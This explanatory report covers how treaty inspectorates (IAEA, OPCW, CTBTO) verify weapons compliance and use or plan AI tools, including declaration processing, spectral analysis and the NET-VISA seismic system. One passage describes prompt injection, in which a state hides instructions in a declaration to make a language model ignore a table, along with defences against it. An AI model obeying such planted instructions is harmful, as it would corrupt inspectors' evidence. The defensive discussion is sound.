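# Using advanced AI to verify arms control on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons

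## How do treaties check that states are not building banned weapons?

Arms control verification means checking whether states keep their promises in treaties that limit or ban weapons. Such treaties exist for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Governments and international bodies monitor compliance using satellites, sensors, written reports and inspections. The need to review all this information has led to interest in artificial intelligence (AI), which some inspectorates already use and researchers propose using much more widely. What AI could add depends on how verification works today, which differs greatly between the three types of weapon.

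Monitoring means collecting information about the activities that a treaty covers, such as by photographing a missile base from orbit or measuring the uranium in a drum. Verification means using that information to judge whether a state is keeping its obligations. Governments make the formal finding that a state has broken a treaty, and they do not make it on technical grounds alone. Woolf (2011), in *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, a guide for members of the US Congress, called this evaluation "essentially a political, rather than technical, process". Treaty texts are sometimes vague about what they forbid, the data always leave some doubt, and political leaders have to decide whether an ambiguous activity matters enough to act on. UNIDIR's *Verification for Outer Space Security* (2024), a background paper from the UN's disarmament research institute, likewise treats monitoring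 results as one factor among several in that decision.

In Iran's case, years passed between the inspectors' findings and a formal judgment by governments. In 2019 and 2020, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the Vienna body that checks civilian nuclear material, visited three places that Iran had not declared to it. They found man-made uranium particles at all three. The head of the IAEA told its governing board in June 2025 that the agency had been asking Iran to explain the particles ever since. That month the board, made up of 35 states, judged Iran's answers inadequate and adopted a resolution finding it in non-compliance. The United States' *U.S. Statement* (2025) to a later meeting called this step "long overdue".

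No one expects these methods to give certainty that a state is complying. In the 1970s, Woolf explains, US officials called a treaty "adequately verifiable" if they had high confidence of detecting a militarily significant violation in time to respond to it. The Reagan administration asked for "effective" verification, which also covered smaller violations that might need only a political response, though the two standards looked much alike once officials had to defend a treaty in the Senate. On either standard, verification can work by making cheating expensive, so an AI tool could be useful without catching every violation. A state that has to build hidden factories to escape detection may decide that the extra weapons are not worth it.

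The difficulty of verification depends largely on what inspectors have to look for. A missile silo is large, fixed and useless for anything else. Uranium is easier to hide, but inspectors can weigh and measure it. A fermenter, the steel tank in which laboratories and factories grow microbes, looks much the same whether the product is a vaccine or a weapon.

### Counting missiles

The United States and the Soviet Union could count each other's silos from space, so their first big nuclear agreements, signed in 1972, relied on national technical means, meaning a state's own satellites, radars and other intelligence. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide its forces from them. An agreement signed in 1979 also required each side to build observable differences into similar weapons that came under different limits, such as bombers that could carry nuclear cruise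 missiles and bombers that could not.

This arrangement did not work well for mobile missiles. By the mid-1980s the Soviet Union was putting long-range missiles on lorries and trains, and US satellites could not monitor the factories all the time or reliably show which departing vehicles carried a missile. The 1991 START treaty therefore let each side fence off the other's final assembly plant for mobile missiles, leave one gate large enough for a missile, and put scales and measuring equipment there. Each missile had a serial number, and its owner had to give 24 hours' notice before moving it to another base. START also allowed many kinds of on-site inspection, in which inspectors visit a place that a treaty covers. The two countries had first accepted extensive inspections on their own soil in 1987, in a treaty on intermediate-range missiles.

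New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010 and which expired in February 2026, was harder to check because it limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads, and satellites cannot see how many warheads a missile carries. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* describes how the two sides checked each other's numbers. Each side gave the other a declaration, a formal report of its relevant sites, materials or activities, which listed the number of warheads on every deployed missile. Ten times a year, inspectors could go to a base at short notice, choose one missile and count its re-entry vehicles, each of which holds a single warhead. The hosts could keep the re-entry vehicles covered during the count. Another eight inspections a year went to sites that held only weapons not ready for launch. Inspectors checked only a tiny share of the missiles, but neither side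 knew in advance which of its missiles they would choose.

Negotiators also designed limits to fit what inspectors could see. New START counted each heavy bomber as one warhead, although it could carry 16 to 20, because bombers normally had no warheads on board to count. Better sensors or AI cannot help when a treaty leaves its terms undefined. The 2002 Moscow Treaty capped deployed strategic warheads at 2,200 but, as Woolf points out, contained no agreed definition of those warheads, so each government announced the number it wished to count.

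These treaties had no independent body to rule on compliance, so the parties judged each other. In January 2023, the US State Department announced that Russia was breaking New START by refusing inspections. *New START Treaty*, a chronology from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US non-profit organisation, reports that Russia suspended its participation three weeks later and accused the United States of serious violations of its own. The two governments could argue such disputes in a joint commission under the treaty, but Russia had already postponed the commission's meeting.

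### Detecting explosions

A nuclear test is conspicuous because it sends waves through rock, water and air, and can release radioactive particles that drift across borders. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions, and states check compliance mainly from a distance. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes a network of about 300 sensor stations around the world, whose recordings analysts use to work out where a blast took place. A shared data centre in Vienna processes the recordings and passes them to member states.

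The treaty has never entered into force, because 44 named countries must ratify it first and several have not. Its sensors already work, but there is no right to send inspectors to the place where the sensors detected something suspicious. Inspections matter because not every large blast is nuclear. Under the treaty, states would be asked to report chemical explosions of more than 300 tonnes of TNT equivalent, which a big mine may set off, so that nobody mistakes one for a nuclear test. The test ban of 1963 left out underground explosions partly because Washington and Moscow could not agree on how many inspections they would need to check them.

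### Accounting for uranium and plutonium

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them and place their nuclear material under "safeguards", the IAEA's system of checks. The agency concentrates on the material because, as Baker notes, getting weapon-usable uranium or plutonium is the hardest step in making a bomb, and both are fairly rare and give off radiation, which makes them unusually easy to track.

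The core of the system resembles a financial audit. A state declares how much nuclear material it has and where, and reports every movement. Inspectors then visit, measure the material, take samples and compare the results with the state's records. Between visits, cameras record what happens in the sensitive parts of a plant, and tamper-evident seals show whether anyone has opened a container. If a seal is intact, inspectors have good reason to rely on the last measurement. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports that the work in 2025 involved nearly 3,000 verifications in the field, nearly 1,000 samples, nearly 1,400 cameras, more than 24,000 seals and more than 2,800 commercial satellite images.

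Nuclear technology is dual-use, meaning it serves both peaceful and weapons purposes. The machines that enrich uranium for a power station can also enrich it for a bomb. But instruments can measure the difference between the two products, so the problem is manageable at sites the agency knows about.

The original inspection system looked mainly at declared facilities, and Baker finds that it repeatedly failed to detect secret ones. Iraq came close to a nuclear weapon while inspectors were visiting the country. Governments responded in the 1990s with the "additional protocol", an extra agreement under which a state declares more and lets inspectors into more places. According to World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018*, inspectors can get access within 24 hours, and sometimes with as little as two hours' notice. They used this access 183 times that year. Inspectors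 still need some idea of where to go, which comes partly from national intelligence agencies' tips.

Baker views the record favourably overall. The strongest widely used system in each of the three nuclear fields (safeguards with an additional protocol, the later US-Russian treaties and the test-ban sensors) has had no known major failure. This evidence is somewhat limited, because a successful secret violation would not appear in the record and Baker counts only a few serious attempts to cheat.

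All of these checks depend on inspectors having access to sites, because satellites can photograph buildings but cannot measure the material inside. The IAEA (2026) stopped its field work in Iran in February 2026 because of the military conflict there, and by June inspectors had returned only to the power station at Bushehr. As a result, according to a joint statement that the UK government (2026) published in June, the agency could draw no conclusion for 2025 about Iranian material that it had been unable to verify, including 440 kg of highly enriched uranium.

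### Chemicals and microbes

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 defines a chemical weapon largely by how its owner intends to use it. It has to, because many of the relevant substances are also used in civilian industry. Chlorine, for example, is used to purify drinking water, but German troops released it as a weapon at Ypres in 1915.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the inspectorate in The Hague, starts from what states declare. States had to report their chemical weapons stockpiles and destroy them while inspectors watched, and all the declared stocks are now gone. Every year, member states also declare plants that make or use certain listed chemicals, and the OPCW inspects a selection of them. The UK government tells companies that most, but not all, declared industrial sites are eligible for inspection. The OPCW can also investigate an alleged chemical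 attack, using a network of approved laboratories to test samples.

To check for activity that states have not declared, the Chemical Weapons Convention allows challenge inspections, in which one state demands the inspection of a suspected site in another. According to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, a research institute in California, the demand can cover any facility, declared or undeclared. On paper this is among the strongest inspection rights in arms control, but no state has ever used it, mostly for political reasons.

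The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectorate and requires no declarations. Since 1987 its members have been politically committed to exchanging information each year on subjects such as biodefence programmes and disease outbreaks, but nobody checks what they send. A state that suspects another of breaking the treaty can consult it or ask the UN Security Council to investigate. Negotiations on a verification protocol collapsed in 2001.

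Methods that work for other weapons also fail for biological ones. Inspectors can account for uranium by weight because a bomb needs a certain amount, and missing kilograms show up in the records. But microbes multiply, so a sample too small for anyone to notice it was missing can fill a tank within days. Workers can then sterilise the tank and go back to making vaccine. An inspector who finds a clean fermenter learns only that the site could make a weapon, which was probably clear before the visit.

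Research suggests that the biological treaty is weak at least partly because of politics, not just because biological weapons are physically hard to check for. *Trust but Quantify*, by Wan, Miars and colleagues, scored 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100 on the strength of their verification provisions. START scored highest, at 58.69, and the Biological Weapons Convention scored 18.82. The paper attributes outliers such as the biological treaty more to the politics of the negotiations than to the danger of the weapons. With START, Washington and Moscow each had the means and the motive to demand strict checks from the other. The scores depend on weights that the researchers chose, and they measure what a treaty provides for, not how well it works. They also cannot separate the effect of politics from that of practicality, because START covered missiles, which are easy to count. The chemical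 treaty is a better comparison because it also covers dual-use industry and defines its weapons by intent, yet it has inspectors. Dual-use technology makes verification harder and less conclusive, but it did not stop governments that wanted verification from setting it up.

### From data to judgment

Proposals to improve these systems use four kinds of AI. One is the classifier, which learns from labelled examples to sort new items into categories, such as satellite images with and without a missile launcher. Its accuracy is limited by the examples it learns from, and there are few confirmed treaty violations to use.

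Anomaly detection avoids that shortage by learning the pattern of normal activity and flagging departures from it. But a departure can have an innocent cause. A plant that runs at night may be breaking the treaty, or it may be filling a large order.

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn from huge amounts of text and can translate, summarise and compare documents. They could read trade records and scientific papers in dozens of languages, but they sometimes produce false statements that are as fluent as true ones.

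An agent is an AI system, usually built around a language model, that pursues a goal by taking many steps and using tools. To investigate a suspicious shipment, it might search company registers, request a satellite image and draft a report. A person might check the work at each stage or only at the end.

The places where these tools could fit follow from the order in which people already do the work.

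| Step | What people do | Where AI can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Photograph sites, run cameras and sensors, receive declarations, carry out inspections | An agent could suggest which image to order or which site to visit |
| Sorting | Pick out what is relevant and reliable | Classifiers and anomaly detection could make the first pass |
| Combining sources | Compare declarations with images, samples and trade records | Language models could match documents and point out contradictions |
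| Interpretation | Work out which activities would explain the evidence, innocent ones included | Language models and agents could propose explanations and test them |
| Judgment | Decide whether the state has broken the treaty and how to respond | AI output could inform the decision, which governments make |

Woolf warns that extra information can complicate the analysis if it is unreliable or conflicts with what analysts already have. A tool that produces thousands of doubtful flags would cause this problem.

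The early steps also matter more than they seem to. An AI verifier is any AI system whose output feeds into a judgment about treaty compliance, so even a system that only sorts images counts as one. If it discards the only photograph that shows a new tunnel entrance, the photograph will never reach the analysts who would interpret it or the board that would vote on it.

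## What do the nuclear and chemical inspectorates use AI for today?

The IAEA already uses AI for some of this early work, mainly to search published information and review camera footage. The OPCW is at an earlier stage. *Artificial Intelligence*, published in March 2026 by a working group of its scientific advisory board, recommends several tools that the organisation would still have to build or buy. Both organisations plan for AI to prepare material and for people to draw the conclusions.

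| Stage | IAEA (nuclear) | OPCW (chemical) |
|---|---|---|
| In use | Ranking public information, analysing satellite images, reviewing surveillance footage, an in-house chatbot | No verification tool reported |
| Under development or test | Processing state reports | Research on identifying chemicals from measurements |
| Only suggested or recommended | Spotting unexpected movements of nuclear material, detecting faults in cameras | Processing declarations, a secure chatbot, looking for anomalies, combining sensors |

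### Images, publications and camera footage

In January 2025 the IAEA's safeguards department invited 30 outside experts on AI to Vienna for three days. According to *Emerging Technologies Workshop*, the department's summary of the meeting, AI was already saving effort in finding and ranking relevant open-source (publicly available) information and in reviewing surveillance footage.

The first job is to help find sites that a state has left out of its declaration, something the agency has long been weak at. *AI for Nuclear Safeguards Verification*, a paper from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, explains that the agency uses machine learning on satellite images and scientific publications to check that declarations are complete. An analyst would want to know, for example, if a state had declared no work on uranium enrichment but its engineers kept publishing papers on fast-spinning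 rotors.

Nobody could read every paper that might matter, so a ranked list is useful even if the software makes mistakes. The more serious mistake is to rank a relevant paper near the bottom, because it may go unread, whereas an irrelevant paper near the top wastes a few minutes of an analyst's time.

The Oak Ridge paper also warns about fake material, including manipulated satellite images, which a state could use to hide a building or incriminate a rival. The workshop's participants were concerned about whether satellite-image models that perform well elsewhere would work on the agency's own problems. For example, a model that counts aircraft at airports accurately may be poor at noticing a new ventilation shaft. The participants suggested that the agency develop internal benchmarks, or standard tests, that reproduce the conditions of safeguards work.

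Surveillance footage suits automation because so little happens in it. A camera in a fuel store records the same still pool for weeks, and the reviewer looks for the few frames in which someone moves a container. Software that picks out those frames can save a lot of work. But the IAEA summary gives no error rates for this or any other tool, so outsiders cannot tell how many important frames the software misses.

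The participants also suggested extending the camera work by trying multimodal models, which handle images and text together, to detect unexpected movements of nuclear material. These models were trained on huge collections of general images, so they can give useful results with few or no labelled examples of the task. That would help the agency, which has hardly any footage of real theft or diversion. The participants also discussed training models on synthetic examples, but they wanted the agency to check whether the results held up in real facilities.

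AI might also detect camera malfunctions. These matter because a gap in the footage can force inspectors to measure material again if they no longer know what happened to it. For the longer term, the IAEA is seeking resources for surveillance that does not depend on ordinary optical images and for AI tools to analyse data, both of which are listed in its *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification*.

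For many of these tasks, the experts at the workshop recommended small models built for one purpose. These models are easier to inspect than a large general system and sometimes perform better. They also suit an organisation with limited computing power.

### State reports and the offline chatbot

The OPCW's working group studied the IAEA as a possible model because both bodies receive sensitive reports in many languages and formats. It found that the IAEA had begun developing AI tools, some built on language models, to turn paper reports into digital text and extract information from electronic ones.

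The software has to keep the text exactly as the state wrote it. If a report gives a stock of uranium as 1,200 kg in one table and 12,000 kg in another, the system records both figures under the IAEA's "as-declared" rule. Correcting one as a typing error could remove the most important thing in the document. A confidence score, which estimates how likely the software's reading is to be correct, helps staff find and investigate discrepancies, because they need to know whether a strange number came from the state or from software that misread a smudged page.

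The IAEA's experience also convinced the OPCW group that quality checks are needed from the start. Staff can test the software on documents whose correct answers they already know, and set an error rate above which they must review its work systematically. The group does not say what error rate the agency considers acceptable.

The IAEA's safeguards department already has a chatbot in service, while the agency's report-processing tools are at an earlier stage. The chatbot can translate, transcribe and summarise documents, extract data from them and work with more than one type of input. It runs on the agency's own computers without an internet connection, so staff can give it confidential documents without sending the contents to an outside company.

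Keeping a chatbot offline protects secrets but does not make its answers more accurate. The workshop's participants called hallucinations, or plausible but false answers, an inevitable feature of language models at the time. Models have improved a great deal since January 2025, but they are still known to invent answers. The participants discussed a partial remedy called retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant passages in a set of documents and the model then answers from them, with references. An analyst can check whether the cited passage supports the answer. The method still fails if the search finds the wrong passage, or if the documents contain no answer and the model gives one anyway.

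### The OPCW's paper problem

The OPCW's working group had 15 members from 14 countries, drawn from the advisory board, universities and industry. They worked through 2025, met in The Hague and Shanghai, and heard from the OPCW's verification and inspection staff and from outside experts. Their report makes 16 recommendations. Its most developed proposal for verification concerns the declarations that states have been sending since 1997.

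About 90 states submit declarations, in any of six official languages. Declarations range from half a page to more than 2,000 pages. Nearly a third of the states do not use the standard formats. These states may send printed pages, handwriting or various kinds of electronic file, and OPCW staff must type in the data by hand, which takes a lot of time and introduces errors. The archives also hold undigitised paper and poor scans that lack basic labels.

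As a result, the OPCW has almost three decades of information that it cannot easily search or compare. This also rules out more ambitious uses of AI for now, such as anomaly detection. The OPCW group acknowledges that the organisation lacks the structured data needed to look for inconsistencies and trends.

Recommendation 7 is therefore to build a system that processes declarations in three steps, with people checking the results:

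1. Software converts old and new declarations into machine-readable text and translates them into English. A reviewer with professional command of both languages checks the translation. Chemical names make this difficult, because the same compound can have different names in different languages and naming systems.
2. The system extracts the relevant details, such as the chemical, quantity and year, and puts them into a standard structure. An expert can edit each record and must approve it before it counts as complete.
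3. The approved records go into a secure database that staff can search by meaning. A search for "organophosphorus chemical weapons" would also find a passage about nerve agents, even if the passage never used the first term.

The system would log when each declaration arrived, who checked the digital version, who approved the extracted data and who viewed the data later. If a number was wrong, staff could use the log to find out whether the software or a reviewer had made the mistake.

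One immediate use would be to match declared imports against declared exports. The chemical treaty lists the chemicals that need monitoring in three schedules, and states report their trade in many of them. Suppose one state declares exporting 10 tonnes of a listed chemical to another, which declares importing only 7. The other three tonnes may have gone to a secret programme, but the gap could also come from a typing error, different rules for counting mixtures, or a shipment that left in December and arrived in January.

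AI helps mostly by getting both governments' figures into the same table, which involves reading handwritten pages and recognising when two names refer to one chemical. Finding the gap then takes only subtraction. Someone would still have to ask the two governments why their figures differ. Comparing the figures also cannot detect a chemical that a state makes and uses entirely within its own borders, or a trade that neither government reports.

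Having every state submit future declarations in a standard electronic format would be a cheaper remedy. But this would not help with the archives, and some states lack the staff and equipment to do it. The working group proposes training these states and pairing them with others that have more experience of AI. An OPCW (2025) note on its earlier AI work, which included a 2024 conference in Morocco, also stressed that all regions should share the benefits.

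The group expects the system to take considerable time and money to set up. Other organisations have had to invest heavily in preparing training data, designing checks and teaching staff to supervise the software. The group recommends starting with a small number of declarations under close supervision and expanding only as confidence grows.

Recommendation 8 is much less definite. In it, the group asks the OPCW's staff to review how they verify compliance and identify where AI could help, for example by finding anomalies in declarations, searching public data or preparing risk assessments before inspections. Its example of using satellite images is studying the terrain around a site to see whether inspectors can reach it, which is a more modest task than looking for undeclared factories and easier to get right.

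Recommendation 13 is for a secure chatbot or agent, modelled partly on the IAEA's. It would translate and summarise documents, draft emails and reports, and answer questions about files that staff gave it. Inspectors could also use it to look up how a detector works or what equipment to expect in a given type of chemical plant. The group wants people to check the chatbot's output before anyone uses it for operations. This matters because a wrong answer about a detector or a plant's equipment could mislead an inspection team in the field.

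Inspectors already need better document tools. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) describes 34 sealed boxes that Syria's new authorities handed over in January 2026. The boxes held more than 50,000 pages on the former government's chemical weapons programme. By the time of the statement, OPCW experts had scanned every page and were working through the contents. Searching by meaning could help with a collection like this, although an analyst would still have to judge whether a document was authentic and complete.

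### From a detector signal to a verdict

Documents show only what a state or its officials wrote down. Inspectors have to take measurements to find out what is in a drum or a soil sample, and machine learning could help them interpret the results.

Nuclear inspectors often have to measure how enriched a sample of uranium is. Uranium-235, the type that sustains a chain reaction, gives off gamma rays with an energy of about 186 kiloelectronvolts. A detector counts the rays at each energy and plots the counts as a spectrum, which has a peak at this energy. If the sample is thick enough, the peak's strength is proportional to the enrichment. The inspector calibrates the detector on a sample of known enrichment, corrects for the container wall and compares the result with the declared enrichment. Machine learning could use the shape of the whole spectrum instead of one peak, which might help when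 the signal is noisy.

With spent fuel, inspectors want to know whether anyone has removed or replaced rods in a fuel assembly. A model could learn how the radiation around complete and incomplete assemblies differs. Real assemblies with missing rods are rare, so much of the training data would have to come from simulations, and any mistake in the simulations could carry over to the model. The IAEA workshop's summary does not list enrichment or spent-fuel measurements among the uses of AI, so both are best regarded as research.

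The OPCW's working group describes chemical measurements in more detail. Suppose inspectors return from the site of an alleged attack with contaminated soil. A laboratory separates the sample into its components, and a mass spectrometer breaks the molecules of each one into charged fragments and records their masses. Software then compares the resulting spectrum, which is somewhat like a fingerprint, with a library of spectra from known chemicals. A good match gives the chemist a likely identification.

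The libraries contain only a fraction of the chemicals that exist, so the search may find nothing. Chemists can then use AI in two ways. In forward modelling, they propose possible structures, a model predicts the spectrum of each, and software finds the prediction closest to the real measurement. In inverse modelling, a model proposes structures that could have produced the measured spectrum. Either method can suggest an identity for a substance that no laboratory has measured before.

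A suggested structure could be wrong, because different molecules can have similar spectra. The laboratory can test it with another technique, such as infrared spectroscopy, which measures how chemical bonds absorb light. If both techniques point to the same structure, the identification is more reliable. Experts would still have to compare the result with reference standards and decide what the sample shows. They would then have to determine separately who released the chemical, because the spectrum doesn't show that.

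The OPCW report describes some spectral predictions as close to experimental accuracy but gives no error rate for this whole chain. It does give figures for a related task, predicting whether a chemical is toxic. In a 2018 study that the working group cites, Luechtefeld, Marsh and colleagues compared predictions for 190,000 chemicals with the results of nine types of toxicity test. The predictions had an average balanced accuracy of 87%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates for toxic and harmless chemicals, so a model cannot score well just by labelling everything harmless. When researchers repeated the animal tests, they got the same result only 81% of the time.

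That is a good result for safety screening, but it may not carry over to chemical weapons. A model does best on chemicals that resemble its training examples, and little public information exists about some of the agents that most worry the OPCW. The group makes this point about four groups of nerve agents that states added to the treaty's strictest schedule in 2020. AI could give inspectors an early estimate of how toxic such an agent is or how easily it evaporates, which would help them choose protective equipment, but they would be unwise to rely on that estimate alone.

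Combining sensors can reduce some of the errors. The working group recommends sensors that measure different properties, because whatever causes an error in one is then unlikely to cause an error in the other. Suppose that each of two sensors raises a false alarm on one harmless sample in 100. If their errors are independent and the system reports a chemical only when both respond, false alarms fall to one in 10,000. But the system also misses more dangerous samples under this rule. If each sensor detects 90% of them, both will respond to only 81%.

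More flexible systems avoid such a strict rule. EU-SENSE, a European research project, used probabilities to combine readings from fixed and mobile sensors, so that each new reading raised or lowered the estimated threat. Other systems give a sensor less weight in weather that is known to disturb it. A system for building fires used one neural network to analyse gas sensor signals, a second to analyse thermal images, and a final layer to combine the two and identify what was burning. In tests it classified every case correctly, including distinguishing smoke from electronic cigarette vapour.

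Nobody in those tests tried to deceive the detector, as a state with a hidden weapons programme might. The working group warns that an adversary who understood a model could design a dangerous compound whose spectrum the software would classify as harmless. Partly for this reason, Recommendation 9 calls for the OPCW to evaluate models for spectra and combined sensors before relying on them, with help from its approved laboratories. The OPCW also ran a research challenge in 2025, in which teams explored uses of AI in chemical analysis. Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, for example, worked on tools to compare samples of chemical warfare agents using mass spectrometry.

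### Rules for using the tools

The OPCW group based much of its advice on what the IAEA had learned, so its proposals have a lot in common with the IAEA's practice. Both the IAEA and the group want a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve an AI output before it has effect. At the IAEA, AI makes no automated decisions on matters significant for verification. According to the workshop's summary, AI also cannot recommend a conclusion about a state, which is stricter than letting it recommend one for an official to approve.

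Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, has had to defend this position publicly because the agency's software has become part of the dispute over Iran's nuclear programme. Citizen Portal, an online news service, quotes him denying that the agency blindly follows "some mysterious AI platform". He described AI as a tool that filters and orders information, and said inspectors draw the conclusions.

His description is reassuring about the final decision but less so about the filtering. An analyst who receives the top 50 results from a million documents has no practical way to check the rest, whereas an expert reviewing a digitised declaration can compare every field with the original page. Human approval is therefore a better safeguard for the OPCW's proposed declaration system than for a search tool, unless someone regularly samples what the software has rejected.

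The rule about keeping text as declared works for a scanned page but not fully for a translation, which always involves some interpretation. The OPCW group's answer is to preserve the original, record every change of format or language, and have an expert validate each one. This matters legally because a state is responsible for what it wrote and could reasonably object to an accusation based on a machine translation.

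Both organisations also keep sensitive data on "air-gapped" systems, which have no connection to outside networks. The OPCW group wants any AI tool that handles such data to work within these limits, preferably on the organisation's own premises. This keeps confidential data from reaching the company that made the model, but staff cannot simply subscribe to the newest commercial system and may have to use older or smaller models.

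An air gap does not stop prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in a document that a language model will read, perhaps telling it to ignore a table. Every declaration comes from a state that may have something to hide. The working group recommends checking and cleaning inputs and monitoring the system continuously. Staff would have to clean a copy, since the original must remain as declared.

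The group's last principle is openness towards states, which should know where the OPCW uses AI, what safeguards apply and how people supervise it. The IAEA's workshop also recommended transparency, but its published summary is too general for a state to learn which model has processed its report or how often that model makes mistakes. A government would need those details to challenge a finding.

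All of these rules depend on enough people understanding the tools. The OPCW group recommends hiring data scientists and software engineers and giving five to ten of the organisation's own specialists advanced training in supervising AI. The specialists are needed because a software engineer may not notice that a neatly extracted record describes a chemical process that could not work.

### Statements and decisions in 2026

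The working group's report was not yet official OPCW policy when it appeared. On 10 March the Director-General told the Executive Council, the 41-state body that oversees the organisation's work, that the advisory board still had to adopt the report formally and that he would then have to endorse it. Hotchkiss, the board's secretary, and Mousannif, the working group's vice-chair, said in their presentation of the findings, *Temporary Working Group on Artificial Intelligence*, that the group had given scientific advice and left political questions to the Director-General and the member states.

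The states' first response was polite and noncommittal. The OPCW's *Report of the 111th Session of the Executive Council* (2026) lists 18 delegations that spoke on emerging technologies but records no decision on them. The European Union (2026) welcomed the work on AI's risks and opportunities, while India (2026) took note of the recommendations, diplomatic wording that does not commit it to act on them. There appears to be no public record yet that the advisory board has adopted the report or that the Director-General has endorsed it.

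The IAEA's public statements in 2026 have been more general. RIA Novosti's *Гросси призвал при развитии ИИ оставить решения за человеком* (2026), a Russian news report from July, reports Grossi's argument that humans must keep the final decision as AI develops. In November, Massimo Aparo, who runs the safeguards department, opened its symposium, held every four years, by calling for more innovation in a changing environment. Xinhua's account of the opening says he pointed to progress on inspectors' equipment and on designing nuclear plants to be easier to inspect, but it mentions no new AI system.

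## Can AI detect a secret nuclear test?

The international body that monitors for nuclear tests has used a form of AI in its routine work since 2018. The software helps its analysts find small earthquakes and explosions that an older automatic system misses. But the analysts still need radioactive evidence or a visit to the site to show that an explosion was nuclear.

### From sensor signals to a list of events

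The body is the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) in Vienna, which runs the sensor network that supports the test ban. In February 2026, according to the CTBTO (2026), 307 of the 337 planned facilities were operating. They use four technologies:

- Seismic stations record vibrations in the ground. The full network will have 50 primary stations and 120 auxiliary ones, which supply extra detail.
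- Hydroacoustic stations record sound travelling through the oceans.
- Infrasound stations record sound in the air that is too low for people to hear.
- Radionuclide stations sample the air for radioactive particles, and some also check for radioactive gases such as xenon, which can seep out of the ground after an underground test.

The seismic and sound stations can detect an explosion and roughly locate it. Only radioactive material can show that the explosion was nuclear, and a well-sealed underground test may release too little to detect. The facilities send 36 gigabytes of data to Vienna every day, according to the Seismological Society of America's *Seismologists Are at the Heart of the Next 30 Years*.

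Most of the AI work concerns the seismic data. At each station, software compares the signal's average strength over the last few seconds with its average over a longer period. If the ratio passes a threshold, the software logs an "arrival" and measures its time, strength and direction. It also measures the angle at which the wave came up through the ground, which gives a rough distance. One event can produce many arrivals, because different kinds of wave take different routes through the Earth. P waves, which compress the rock, arrive first, followed by S waves, which shake it from side to side.

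The harder task is to work out which arrivals at different stations came from the same event. *NET-VISA*, a 2013 paper by Arora, Russell and Sudderth, explains why. Nobody knows exactly how fast waves travel between any two points on Earth. As many as 90% of arrivals are false, mostly because of local noise. Thousands of arrivals a day can also be combined in an enormous number of ways. The data centre's automatic system at the time, called Global Association, missed nearly a third of the events that mattered, and about half of the events it reported were not real. A large team of analysts corrected its list by hand.

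### How NET-VISA works

Global Association groups arrivals using rules of thumb. NET-VISA instead contains a statistical model of how events produce arrivals, and it searches for the list of events that best explains what the stations recorded. It uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in the light of evidence:

P(events | arrivals) ∝ P(events) × P(arrivals | events)

The left side is the probability of a particular list of events, given the recorded arrivals. The first term on the right is how likely that list was before anyone looked at the recordings, and the second is how likely those events were to produce those arrivals. The software estimates most of the required numbers from past data.

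For the first term, the model assumes that events of magnitude 2 or more happen at random, averaging 4.6 an hour worldwide, and become ten times rarer with each one-point increase in magnitude. It assigns nearly all the probability to places near past activity but spreads 0.1% evenly over the globe. That 0.1% matters for a test ban because a state could set off a bomb where no one has ever recorded an earthquake.

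For the second term, the model predicts when each of 14 types of wave should reach each station, allowing for random errors. It also estimates the chance that the station will detect the wave, which depends on the event's magnitude, depth and distance. Each station has its own rate of false arrivals. A strong wave also leaves a long tail of vibration that can trigger the detector again, and these repeat detections make up as many as half of all arrivals. If the model did not allow for them, the software would attribute them to events that never happened.

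The model can also use the absence of a signal as evidence. If a station had a 90% chance of detecting a proposed event but recorded nothing, the model multiplies the event's probability by 0.1. Older methods typically ignored stations that detected nothing.

No computer could try every possible list of events, so NET-VISA improves its list step by step. It works through the data in overlapping half-hour windows and at first treats every new arrival as noise. Then it repeats several kinds of move:

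1. It uses an arrival's direction and angle to work back to a rough place and time, and proposes an event nearby that would explain as many arrivals as possible.
2. It assigns each arrival to the event that explains it best, or returns it to the noise.
3. It tries 100 small random changes to each event's place, depth, time and magnitude, and keeps the best version.
4. It deletes any event that explains the data less well than noise would.

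The software produces a single best list of events, which can hide uncertainty. For one weak event north of New Zealand, more than one location fitted the data well, and the software selected one about 200 km from where the analysts placed it. Seismologists can read and correct each of the model's assumptions, which is an advantage over many other AI systems.

### Results and routine use

Arora and colleagues tested NET-VISA on seven days of data that they had not used to train it. They counted how many of the events on the analysts' final list each automatic system had found.

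| Magnitude | Events on the analysts' list | Found by Global Association | Found by NET-VISA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 3 | 36 | 50.0% | 88.9% |
| 3 to 4 | 558 | 66.5% | 88.0% |
| Above 4 | 164 | 86.6% | 92.1% |
| Unknown | 74 | 64.9% | 83.8% |
| All | 832 | 69.7% | 88.5% |

NET-VISA missed about 60% fewer events than the older system, without reporting more false ones. It improved most on small events and on events detected only by stations to one side, which is the mix of evidence a small secret test might leave. The comparison slightly favoured NET-VISA, because only it could use auxiliary stations to propose events.

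The analysts' list was also an imperfect standard. A much denser national network recorded 132 earthquakes in the continental United States. The analysts had found 3% of them and NET-VISA 14.4%, so some of the events counted as NET-VISA's errors were probably real. Both figures are low because most of these earthquakes were tiny.

Since January 2018, the data centre has run NET-VISA alongside its older system, Global Association. Analysts still begin with Global Association's list, then check the additional events NET-VISA proposes. In the 1,200 days after the change, their final list contained 4.6% more events than in the 1,200 days before, or about seven more a day.

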